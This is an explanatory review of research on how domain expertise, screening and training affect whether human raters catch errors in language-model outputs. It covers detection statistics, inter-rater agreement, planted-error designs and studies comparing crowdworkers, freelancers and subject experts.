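# Domain expertise and rater training as factors in catching errors in language-model outputs

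## What does catching an error involve, and how is it measured?

People check much of the text that language models generate. Some score answers so that researchers can compare models, some make judgements that developers use as training data, and some are professionals who read a draft before they rely on it. The word "rater" here covers all of them. Raters miss many errors, and researchers have looked for the reasons in domain expertise, meaning what a rater knows about the subject of the answer, and in rater training, meaning how someone has prepared the rater to judge answers.

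A subtle error is a mistake in fluent, plausible text that only someone who knows the subject or checks a source will notice. One appeared in a 2024 paper from Google researchers introducing Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models. In an example from the paper, the model reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a head scan. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The phrase sounds like normal radiology, but the brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, and doctors typically treat strokes in the two very differently. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them caught the mistake. Bryan Moore, a board-certified neurologist, caught it.

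Moore first had to suspect a phrase that looked correct. He then had to know the right term or look it up. Finally, he had to report the error, which he did both to the authors and publicly. Google corrected its blog post and called the error a misspelling, but the paper still contained it when The Verge published its story.

A rater can fail at any of these steps, and fluent writing makes the first one harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to trust well-structured answers, filled in gaps themselves and had difficulty spotting logical contradictions. Their scores stayed mostly positive even when the content was biased, contradictory or out of date. A tool's good track record has a similar effect. Maulin Shah, a hospital system's chief medical information officer, told The Verge that doctors stop reading a tool's expansions of their shorthand after seeing enough correct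 ones.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of overseeing an AI system in much the same way. The overseer must have access to the relevant cues, notice them, interpret them correctly, and then have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene. In this framework, training helps the overseer notice and interpret cues, as do clear standards and feedback on past outcomes. Domain knowledge is part of the ability to intervene, and breaches of a field's own rules count among the cues. For the basilar ganglia error, this suggests that an hour of instruction could teach a rater to check every anatomical term against a reference work and how to report a mismatch, but not to recognize the wrong term at a glance. Subject knowledge matters most at the second step, but it also helps with the first, because a false term stands out only to a reader who knows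 the correct one.

A rater can notice an error without acting on it, so the number of errors a study counts as caught depends on what it records. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 raters to score teaching videos alone and then showed them an AI system's scores, some of which the researchers had falsified. The raters recorded how far they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own. They agreed much less with the falsified scores (2.73 on a five-point scale, against 3.85 for correct ones), but they revised their own scores about as often after a falsified AI score (21% of the time) as after a correct one (17%). This was not a failure by the raters, since keeping one's own score is often the right response to bad advice. But a study that recorded only the final scores would have missed almost all of the errors they caught.

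### Who the raters are

Crowdworkers take short paid tasks through an open online marketplace and need not know the subject. Trained annotators also lack credentials in the subject, but they have passed a test or received instruction in the task. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), for example, used the marketplace Prolific to recruit fluent English speakers with a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of at least 99%, then kept the 21 who scored above 80% on ten test items. Domain experts have a degree, a licence or work experience in the subject of the answer.

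Published studies use the word "expert" more loosely. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study held at least an undergraduate degree and had taught before. Those in Kamoi, Das and colleagues' *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) were 14 faculty members and graduate students. Those in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had worked as professional copy-editors or writers for 15 to 30 years. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research code, had stricter criteria. Each expert had to meet two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed publications; two recent first-author papers at leading venues; and a record of reviewing or comparable standing. Medical studies may require a licence to practise. A finding that "experts" caught a given share of errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined the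 term.

Expertise also depends on the question, since a cardiologist who rates an answer about tax law is not a domain expert. Studies often combine expertise with training. The experts in *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, included lawyers with substantial practice, and they worked from scored examples and short written guidance for difficult cases. A good result from such a panel could come from the raters' expertise or from their training.

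### Kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a false statement. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that dates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August 5, 1776. To catch the mistake, a rater has to know or look up the true date, July 4.

An unsupported statement goes beyond the material the answer is supposed to rest on, but it may still be true. For example, if a summary of a patient's notes mentions a penicillin allergy and the notes contain nothing about allergies, the statement is unsupported even if the patient is allergic. Kamoi and colleagues use separate error categories for the factual correctness of what a model recalls from its training and for faithfulness to the text that the user supplied. To check faithfulness, a rater needs the source text and patience, but often doesn't need credentials.

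Omissions are harder to catch because there are no wrong words to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested automated reviewing by inserting 100 errors into ten psychology papers. A first attempt failed, and making good test items turned out to require deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how the study's main measure was calculated. The remaining text was still fluent and contained nothing false. A reader would notice the gap only if they already expected a paper of this kind to include that sentence, so subject knowledge probably matters more for omissions than for either of the other kinds of error.

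### Hits, false alarms and precision

Suppose a rater reads 200 answers, of which 20 contain an error, and flags 30 of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| All answers | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Suppose a rater checks 200 answers, 20 of which contain errors, and flags 30, of which 12 are real errors. The hit rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real errors that the rater flags (12 of 20, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the rater wrongly flags (18 of 180, or 10%). Precision is the share of flags that are right (12 of 30, or 40%). Accuracy is the share of all answers that the rater judges correctly (174 of 200, or 87%). When errors are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how often the rater leaves correct answers unflagged, so a rater who flagged nothing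 would catch no errors but score 90%.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If 100 of the 200 answers had been wrong, the rater, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would have flagged 60 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, and precision would have risen to 86%.

The hit rate is also not enough by itself, because anyone can raise it by flagging more answers. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) distinguish sensitivity from response bias, using signal detection theory, the psychological study of how people tell signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is the person's tendency to report an error, given the same apparent evidence. A standard index of sensitivity, d′, converts the hit rate and false-alarm rate into positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first: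 d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). For the rater in the table, this gives 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. A more suspicious colleague who flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 36 of the 180 correct ones has a higher hit rate, 75%, but d′ is again about 1.5. Training that only made raters more suspicious could produce this change, which would look like an improvement if only hit rates were reported.

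Figures from actual studies vary widely. Kamoi and colleagues tested people on errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2, both models from 2023, had made in tasks needing only school mathematics and encyclopaedia-level knowledge. Hit rates ran from 82% to 100% and precision from 95% to 100%, on 35 answers for each combination of task and model. Between 62% and 81% of the answers in the full collection contained an error, so flagging answers at random would have given a precision of about 62% to 81%.

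The raters in Dong and colleagues' teaching-video study did far worse, catching 44% of falsified scores with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The researchers counted a catch when a rater marked 1 or 2 out of 5 for agreement with a falsified score. Raters caught 29% of the falsified scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. The researchers had removed cases that required subject knowledge from outside the video, so the 44% reflects attention and readiness to disagree far more than expertise.

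### Agreement between raters

Many studies have no list of known errors to score against. They instead report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often raters give the same item the same label. Raw agreement is misleading for the same reason that accuracy is, so researchers usually correct it for chance.

Take two raters who each flag 10% of items and agree on 84%. If both flagged at random, they would both flag an item 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone yields 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out alongside its main rivals, measures how much of the remaining room the raters have covered:

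κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score here is low because the two raters each flag 10 of the 100 items but have only two of those in common. They also agree on 82 other items, but only in that neither rater saw anything wrong with them.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters in which every item receives the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings and graded scales, where a 2 against a 3 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 5.

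All these coefficients depend strongly on how rare the flagged label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs and decided whether each was fit for breeding. For the left eyes, the specialists agreed in 53 cases (88%), but nearly all of those were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The same pattern appears in text annotation. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four studies with fewer than 14% positive labels in which raw agreement exceeded 85% and alpha stayed below 0.45.

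Error detection usually involves this kind of imbalance. Two raters with the 60% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the table, making their mistakes independently, would reach a kappa of about 0.18 if a tenth of the answers were wrong and about 0.27 if half were. A low kappa can therefore occur because the models make few errors, as well as because the raters are poor or because qualified people disagree about facts.

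The opposite mistake, reading high agreement as a sign of correctness, is more serious. Agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently but, as James points out, not that they are measuring the right thing. In Dong and colleagues' study, a teaching video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in a stage called prophase I. Cells actually copy their DNA before division begins. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked on lacking the knowledge to judge it. The raters' hit rate on this error was zero, which no agreement coefficient could have revealed.

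### Planted errors

Researchers need to know where the errors are to measure directly whether people catch them, and the surest way to know is to insert them. They take an answer they trust, introduce a mistake, record its position and see who finds it. They also mix in unaltered answers to measure the false-alarm rate. When the mistakes are the model's own, someone must first find them all, and the hit rate leaves out any error this search misses.

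Gharsallah and colleagues automated the process. A language model paraphrases a correct answer, and the program picks out the names, numbers and qualifiers that carry its meaning. The program discards those already given in the question and ranks the rest by importance. A model then changes them group by group, producing four increasingly wrong versions of each answer. They built this to test automatic fact-checking metrics, but the same method can produce test items for people.

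Its example also shows that a planted error can contradict the text around it. The altered version moves the Declaration's adoption to August 5 but keeps the holiday's name, the Fourth of July, and the statement that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A rater with no knowledge of American history could catch the error by comparing the dates.

Other planted errors are not actually errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of mistakes that language models inserted into scientific papers, human checkers confirmed that 53 of 59 insertions from one model and 57 of 59 from another were real errors. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of the 34 scores they had falsified. Without such screening, a rater who correctly accepts a harmless change is counted as having missed an error.

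The more serious weakness is that planted errors may differ from the mistakes models actually make. Gharsallah and colleagues note that BUMP, an earlier collection of corrupted news summaries, used only errors written by people because model-written ones were systematically different. The clearest measurement of the gap comes from *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which examined automated checks on models that turn plain-language questions into database queries. Checks that used a language model as judge held back 70% to 90% of planted errors, depending on the type. The full scoring system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. The study had no human raters, so the gap for people could be larger or smaller, but a high catch rate on planted errors is best read as an optimistic estimate.

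Kamoi and colleagues rejected artificial mistakes for this reason and collected natural ones. One annotator labelled each answer and another verified the label, at about six minutes per case. To keep the labels reliable, they also avoided tasks that require expert knowledge, which would have been too difficult for their annotators. This excluded the answers on which a domain expert would have the greatest advantage.

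## How much do crowdworkers miss that screened or professional raters catch?

Raters can catch some errors without specialist knowledge. If a summary reverses who knocked down whom in a story, anyone who reads the story can see the mistake. On such tasks, raters differ mainly in how carefully they read and how well they follow instructions. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, gave a task of this kind to both crowdworkers and professional writers.

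The researchers needed people to check summaries, averaging about 230 words, of English science-fiction stories that average about 5,200. In the qualification test, each candidate saw a summary with one clause highlighted and decided whether the story supported that clause. Half of the clauses contained a planted error, so a candidate who guessed would score about 50%. To plant an error, the researchers inserted a negation or swapped one name for another, then checked by hand that the story no longer supported the clause.

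Krishna and colleagues compared crowdworkers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk with freelancers they found on the hiring site Upwork, who had professional writing experience. The crowdworkers held Mechanical Turk's "Master's" qualification and had an approval rating of at least 90% for past work. They judged 62% of the clauses correctly, and agreement among three raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.15. The freelancers judged 90% correctly, with a kappa of 0.71. The crowdworkers therefore made nearly four times as many mistakes, but these include false alarms as well as missed errors, because the researchers report only accuracy for this test.

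This was a hiring test. The researchers interviewed nine freelancers, paid them about $15 an hour for the test and hired the six who scored 85% or better. All six had a degree and were native or bilingual speakers of English, and most had worked as editors, proofreaders, copywriters or teachers. Krishna and colleagues do not give the number of crowdworkers or make clear whether the 90% covers all nine freelancers or only the six they hired. If it covers only the six, selecting them by score raised the figure. The freelancers were also competing for further work, which gave them a reason to take care. The 28-point gap probably reflects screening and motivation as well as skill.

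The freelancers' advantage had limits, as they agreed with each other less when the text was technical. Their kappa was 0.74 on the actual story summaries, but it fell to 0.53 when three of them, who had experience reading biomedical articles, checked summaries of biomedical papers. Some of that fall comes from how common each label was. Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one half for a yes-or-no question whatever the mix of labels, fell less, from 0.76 to 0.65.

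Researchers have often relied on crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 44 papers from 2018 to 2022 in which people evaluated systems for writing long summaries. Nine used Mechanical Turk workers, and 11 gave no details about their raters. Crowdworkers and professional translators can also judge the same machine translations differently.

### Can more raters replace better ones?

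Crowdworkers are cheap, so researchers often hire several for each item and take the majority vote. Suppose that each worker is right 62% of the time, that all clauses are equally hard and that the workers make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.62³ + 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 ≈ 0.24 + 0.44 = 0.68

Three workers together would be right about 68% of the time. Nine would reach 77%, and it would take roughly 27 to match one freelance writer's 90%.

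The kappa of 0.15 gives a rough check on whether the mistakes were in fact independent. Two independent workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). Half of the clauses contained errors, so if workers were as likely to miss an error as to raise a false alarm, chance agreement would be 50%:

κ = (0.53 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.06

If the workers strongly tended to pass or to flag most clauses, the predicted kappa would be higher, but at 62% accuracy it could not exceed 0.14. The observed kappa was slightly above that, which suggests that the workers tended to get the same clauses wrong. But the numbers of workers and clauses are unknown, so chance could also explain a difference this small.

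Voting cannot correct shared mistakes. In an extreme case, if every worker knew the answer for the same 24% of clauses and guessed on the rest, each would score 62%, because half of the guesses would be right. Kappa would be 0.24, and a majority vote among any number of workers would do no better than a single worker. The observed kappa lies about halfway between this case and full independence. If difficulty instead varied smoothly from clause to clause, by just enough to produce a kappa of 0.15, most workers would be wrong on about a fifth of the clauses, and accuracy would level off at around 79% however large the crowd. That ceiling depends heavily on how difficulty is distributed, but a modest amount of shared error can keep a large crowd below one good reader.

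Combining several crowdworkers' judgements can work well on easier material. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected ten judgements per item from Mechanical Turk workers on five language tasks and compared them with expert labels. When workers scored news headlines for emotions such as anger and joy, the average of four workers was about as good as one expert across all the ratings. On ratings of fear, even the average of ten workers was slightly worse than one expert.

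Another of their tasks comes closer to error detection. Workers read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". A vote of ten workers matched the reference labels 89.7% of the time, while experts in earlier studies agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of items from the same collection. In one case, nine of ten workers correctly rejected an expert label that treated "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company. But these workers had only a short text to read, while Krishna and colleagues' workers had to find the relevant passage in a story of several thousand words, which gives a hurried reader far more chances to make mistakes.

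Snow and colleagues also improved the vote by giving more weight to workers who had done well on items with known answers. In a simple version of this rule, each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of accuracy / (1 − accuracy), so a worker at 62% gets a weight of 0.49 and a writer at 90% gets 2.20. One writer would outweigh four crowdworkers who all disagreed, but not five, again assuming independent mistakes. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version, which raised accuracy on the sentence task by an average of four percentage points.

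*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known case for using crowds as fact-checkers. The study used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for checking, many because they were possibly false or misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article online, while 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Workers took an average of 36 seconds per rating.

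The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When workers saw the publisher's name, the average rating of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 workers the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Choosing workers with more political knowledge did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers, so in this study a larger crowd could make up for some lack of knowledge.

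The benchmark was not very demanding, though, because all three fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. The comparison also favours the crowd because it uses the average of the three fact-checkers' ratings, which is steadier than any one fact-checker's. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.62 with each of the others' would correlate at about 0.72 with their average, so the crowd of 22 did not quite match an additional professional. Allen and colleagues also warn that individual workers often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well, so the result supports averaging many ratings but not relying on a single crowdworker.

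*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) concluded that ordinary users could not identify false news in real time as well as professionals. The researchers sent 135 popular articles from low-quality sources to fact-checkers and to about 90 American adults a day, according to their account in Tech Policy Press, *A Modest Ox* (2021). Everyone had to respond within 72 hours of an article's publication. A single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Simple votes by randomly chosen or politically balanced crowds stayed below 63%, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning method for combining the answers reached 68%, on articles for which the professional benchmark was 69.4%.

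The researchers suggest three reasons for the different results. Their articles all came from low-quality sources, many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old and so easier to judge, and their own participants read whole articles instead of headlines. They also point to a limit on the usual argument for crowds. In Francis Galton's 1907 example, visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was off by only a pound. Nobody had disguised the ox's weight, but people write false stories to be believed, so many readers may go wrong in the same direction. A language model's errors can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive, because an error that sounds plausible to one hurried reader will probably sound plausible to others.

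### When the whole crowd misses the error

Crowdworkers did badly in a direct test of voting on factual consistency. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, re-examined four collections of paired texts, drawn from summarization, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing. The task was to judge whether one text agreed with the facts in the other. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 400 pairs and briefly explained each answer. Workers needed at least 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate to take part.

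The researchers read every submission and rejected 49% of them, mostly because the explanation was meaningless, contradicted the answer or was an obvious copy. Even the accepted work had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.07. The majority vote labelled 76% of the pairs consistent, compared with about 37% in the original labels, and its agreement with the corrected labels was close to random.

Voting did not help because the workers missed many of the same errors. Of the pairs that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. No voting rule could have caught those errors, since none of the three workers had flagged them. A fourth worker might have, but the workers as a group called far too many pairs consistent, and a majority vote tends to strengthen a shared bias like this.

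The experts were two of the researchers, who had no special credentials in the texts' subjects but knew the task well and read carefully. Working separately, they labelled 222 pairs on which a group of language models had disagreed with the original label, and reached a kappa of 0.49. On pairs with the same kind of disagreement, the crowdworkers' kappa was −0.004, no better than chance. The experts' kappa rose to 0.85 after they discussed their differences, but that figure shows how far they could settle disputes and shouldn't be read as independent agreement.

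The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, also did better than the crowd. GPT-4's answers to four differently worded prompts agreed with a kappa of 0.71, and those of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with a kappa of 0.75. However, comparing one model's answers to four versions of the same question is a weaker test of agreement than comparing several people working separately, and four different models agreed at only 0.52. The models' combined labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.83 against the corrected labels. This comparison somewhat favours the models because the experts reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed with the original label, so any error that both the models and the original annotators missed remained in the corrected labels.

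Nahum and colleagues also looked at SummEval, a collection of summaries that both crowdworkers and experts had scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and consistency with the source. These crowdworkers had a much stronger record, with at least 10,000 approved tasks. They agreed with one another almost as much as the experts did (alpha of 0.50 versus 0.58), yet their scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores. The expert scores are not a perfect standard, but this pattern is consistent with the crowdworkers sharing their own way of judging summaries.

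Some crowdworkers now paste tasks into chatbots, which could explain part of these poor results. Nahum and colleagues disabled copying on their task page to discourage this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* describes similar precautions in a study of text coding, including several bot checks. The crowdworkers still agreed with the original human coders less than language models did. Careless or unskilled reading is therefore still a likely cause, although neither study can rule out chatbot use entirely.

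### Which kinds of screening help

Approval ratings did little to identify good raters in these studies. Workers with a 97% approval rate had a kappa of 0.07 in Nahum and colleagues' study, and workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master's" qualification scored 62% in Krishna and colleagues' study. An approval rating shows that earlier clients accepted a worker's submissions, but many of those clients may never have checked the answers closely.

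Self-declared expertise can be a poor guide to accuracy. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to people in general or to one specific person. Crowdworkers on Prolific who had listed skills in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowdworkers 69.0%. Hartmann suspects that the category was too vague to pick out people who had studied linguistics. Hartmann also recruited seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes. They averaged 80.8%, even though they were not native speakers, but with so few students the difference from the crowdworkers was not statistically significant.

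A test on the task itself is more promising, because it measures the ability researchers need. Krishna and colleagues tested nine freelancers with planted errors and rejected three. They did not test a large number of crowdworkers and keep only the best, so their comparison does not show how many good raters a marketplace might contain.

Nahum and colleagues offer some evidence that good crowdworkers exist. The people who labelled more pairs tended to be more accurate, though most workers stopped after a few. The data cannot show whether the more active workers learned from practice or whether careful workers were more likely to continue. It is therefore unclear whether researchers would do better to give ordinary workers more items or to find careful ones with a test at the start. Finding good workers also takes money and time. Nahum and colleagues paid $572 for 1,200 accepted judgements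 and then went through about five rounds of reviewing and replacing work.

### What careful raters still miss

Better raters also miss errors. When Nahum and colleagues' two experts compared their answers, 69% of the changes they made were from "consistent" to "inconsistent". In those cases, one expert had found a problem that the other had missed and could point it out. A second careful rater therefore helps, provided the two discuss their answers. Averaging their separate scores would have obscured the disagreement without resolving it.

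A recheck of another collection found more missed errors. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, started from news summaries that earlier annotators had labelled. They had a language model list as many possible errors as it could, then reviewed the list themselves and removed the false alarms. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with the source, 128 contained at least one error. Across the whole collection, the number of known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

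The model showed the reviewers where to look, which gave them an advantage over the earlier annotators. Judging a suggested error is easier than finding one in an unmarked text, so the result does not show that the reviewers would have caught more on their own. It does suggest that raters miss many errors because they read past them, and that they would recognize those errors on a second look. The researchers removed 181 examples because even then they could not decide whether a suggestion was a real error.

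Professional experience did not guarantee that raters would catch errors either. All the raters in Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos had taught, but they caught 44% of falsified AI scores, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some scores were deliberately false.

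If half of the AI scores had been false, the raters would have been 67% accurate at these rates, only five percentage points above Krishna and colleagues' crowdworkers. The gap is small partly because the raters flagged few scores of any kind. Their d′, which measures how well they told false scores from true ones and allows for that caution, was about 1.1. Krishna and colleagues' crowdworkers would have a d′ of about 0.6 and the freelance writers about 2.6, if both groups missed errors as often as they raised false alarms.

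The tasks are too different for these figures to rank the three groups. Whether a story supports a clause is a factual question, but the quality of a lesson is partly a matter of opinion. Before the teaching-video raters saw any AI scores, their agreement with one another had an alpha of only 0.38, so a rater who accepted a falsified score may sometimes have had a defensible reason.

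## What do domain experts notice in long answers, and what do they still miss?

A rater can check a summary against the story. In long-form question answering, where a system answers a question in one or more paragraphs, there is often no such text to check against, so knowledge of the subject should matter more. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) was the first close study of how domain experts judge these answers.

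The researchers hired 13 experts on Upwork in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it, for example as a teacher. Good candidates were hard to find, and of the 35 people who took a paid trial, only these 13 both qualified and agreed to continue. The questions came from two Reddit forums. For each question, an expert read two answers, chose the better one and explained the choice in a paragraph, which took 15 to 30 minutes. The experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers, since some pairs went to more than one expert. A version of GPT-3 wrote one of the answers in 75 of the pairs, and people wrote all the other answers.

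Some of the experts' explanations depend on knowledge that a general reader would probably lack. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots down, which they do not. Another compared two answers about why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides, and preferred GPT-3's because it covered more causes, but noticed that both left out genetics.

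In the same judgement, the expert let a weak claim pass. The expert credited GPT-3 for the causes it gave, including that hair at the sides gets less sun. This explanation is doubtful because doctors attribute the pattern mainly to inherited differences in how hair follicles respond to a hormone.

Xu and colleagues studied what experts attend to by comparing 50 explanations from experts with 50 from non-experts who had rated answers for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on a model that searches the web. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the non-experts 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the non-experts. The non-experts more often chose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

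This comparison is weak evidence that experts catch more errors. The two groups judged different questions and answers from different models, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The experts were also asked to quote any factual mistakes, explain them and list any part of the question that an answer had missed. The *WebGPT* raters could leave out the explanation, and their explanations averaged 46 words, compared with 174 for the experts. Raters are more likely to mention errors when they write more and are asked about errors. The difference in completeness, 12 against 6 in samples of 50, is also small enough to be due to chance.

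Xu and colleagues call the *WebGPT* raters crowdworkers, but they were closer to trained annotators. According to *WebGPT*, they were contractors who watched an instruction video and passed a paid trial lasting several hours. Most had a degree. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison and had documents to check the answers against. One rater noticed that an answer described pi bonds as the weakest chemical bonds, when its sources described them only as weaker than sigma bonds. The rater could catch this error by reading the source carefully, without a chemistry degree.

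Raters can also mention factuality without detecting an error, for example by writing, perhaps wrongly, that both answers are accurate. Nobody had a full list of the mistakes in the answers, so the study could not measure what share of them either group caught. The experts preferred GPT-3's answers to popular human ones 62% of the time, but this does not show how many mistakes they caught. The model may have made fewer mistakes or written more clearly, or the experts may have missed some of its mistakes.

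### A test with hidden errors

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how many errors experts catch. They studied the long research reports that AI systems write after searching the web and reading many sources. A single report can contain hundreds of claims, and they found that a difficult claim can take hours to check.

The raters were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area they were checking. The researchers chose current students because more senior academics had often been less attentive to fine details in early trials. Each student proposed six research questions, and three AI systems wrote reports on them. The student then chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The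 final test set had 15 reports, which implies only five students. One unusually careful or careless student could therefore noticeably change the result.

The students checked about 40 sentences from each report. The researchers favoured sentences that were central to the report and those an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. Students could label a sentence supported, contradictory (a reliable source refutes it) or inconclusive (the evidence is missing or too weak). A sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was supported.

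About a quarter of the sentences were hidden test items with known answers. To make the false ones, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, using a list of mistakes they had seen AI systems make:

- Some alterations gave a finding the wrong source. One report credited a 2025 paper with a finding about mobile genes and a 2012 paper with a finding about less mobile ones, and the researchers swapped the two papers.
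- Others distorted the evidence. The researchers changed an estimate that one bacterial cell in 1,000 carries an antibiotic resistance gene to one in 300.
- A third group claimed too much. A study had found that persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores in a foreign language, and the altered sentence made it the main one.

The researchers could make these items without deep knowledge of each field, because they only had to confirm that their own change had introduced an error. For the true items, they chose narrow, cited claims, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source supported each claim. The researchers planned to have one supported claim for every four unsupported ones.

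The students knew that their work included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Without an AI checker's verdicts, they labelled 60.8% of the hidden items correctly. About a month after the main work, the researchers showed them these items and explained how the items were made, and the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers. Errors in the answer key therefore explain very little of the low score, although people can accept an explained answer more easily than they can find it alone.

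### How low is 60.8%?

The final test set contained 143 hidden items, of which 120 were false and 23 were true. A rater who called all of them unsupported would have scored 83.9%, which is 23 percentage points better than the experts. Calling every claim unsupported would have failed on the reports as a whole, because the final labels marked about 73% of the claims that the researchers had not altered as supported. The experts had no reason to expect that five out of six hidden items would be false.

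The experts judged 87 of the 143 items correctly, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the items were planted errors and only 23 were true claims, that figure mostly reflects how many errors they caught. If they accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the errors, or 53%. If they rejected all 23, they caught 87, or 73%. The real figure is probably nearer 53%, since the true claims were narrow and had sources that supported them. These specialists were checking reports in their own fields, yet they probably missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

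This calculation assumes that either "contradictory" or "inconclusive" counted as a correct answer for a false item. Huang and colleagues say they merged the two labels when scoring automatic checkers. They don't say whether they did the same for the experts, but they probably did, because they describe the altered sentences simply as unsupported. If they required the exact label, an expert who marked a false claim "inconclusive" when the key said "contradictory" would have lost the point despite noticing a problem. The hit rate would then be higher than the calculation suggests, and a rater who gave every item the same label could score less than 83.9%.

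The experts' 60.8% is not comparable to the similar 62% that crowdworkers scored in Krishna and colleagues' test on story summaries. Half of the items in that test were false. A rater who catches 55% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of true claims would score about 61% on the hidden items here, but 72.5% on an evenly split test. The research reports were also much harder to check than a story summary.

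*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the researchers' Amazon Science post about the work, attributes the problem to the difficulty of the task rather than a lack of expertise. But only experts took the test, so it cannot show how much their knowledge helped them compared with other careful readers.

Knowledge was not enough, perhaps partly because the planted errors were hard to catch from memory. An expert on antibiotic resistance may know both of the papers that the researchers swapped and still not remember which one reported which finding, so the only reliable way to catch the swap is to open the papers. Expertise helps a rater find and understand the right paper, but the rater still has to decide that this sentence, out of about 40 in the report, is worth checking.

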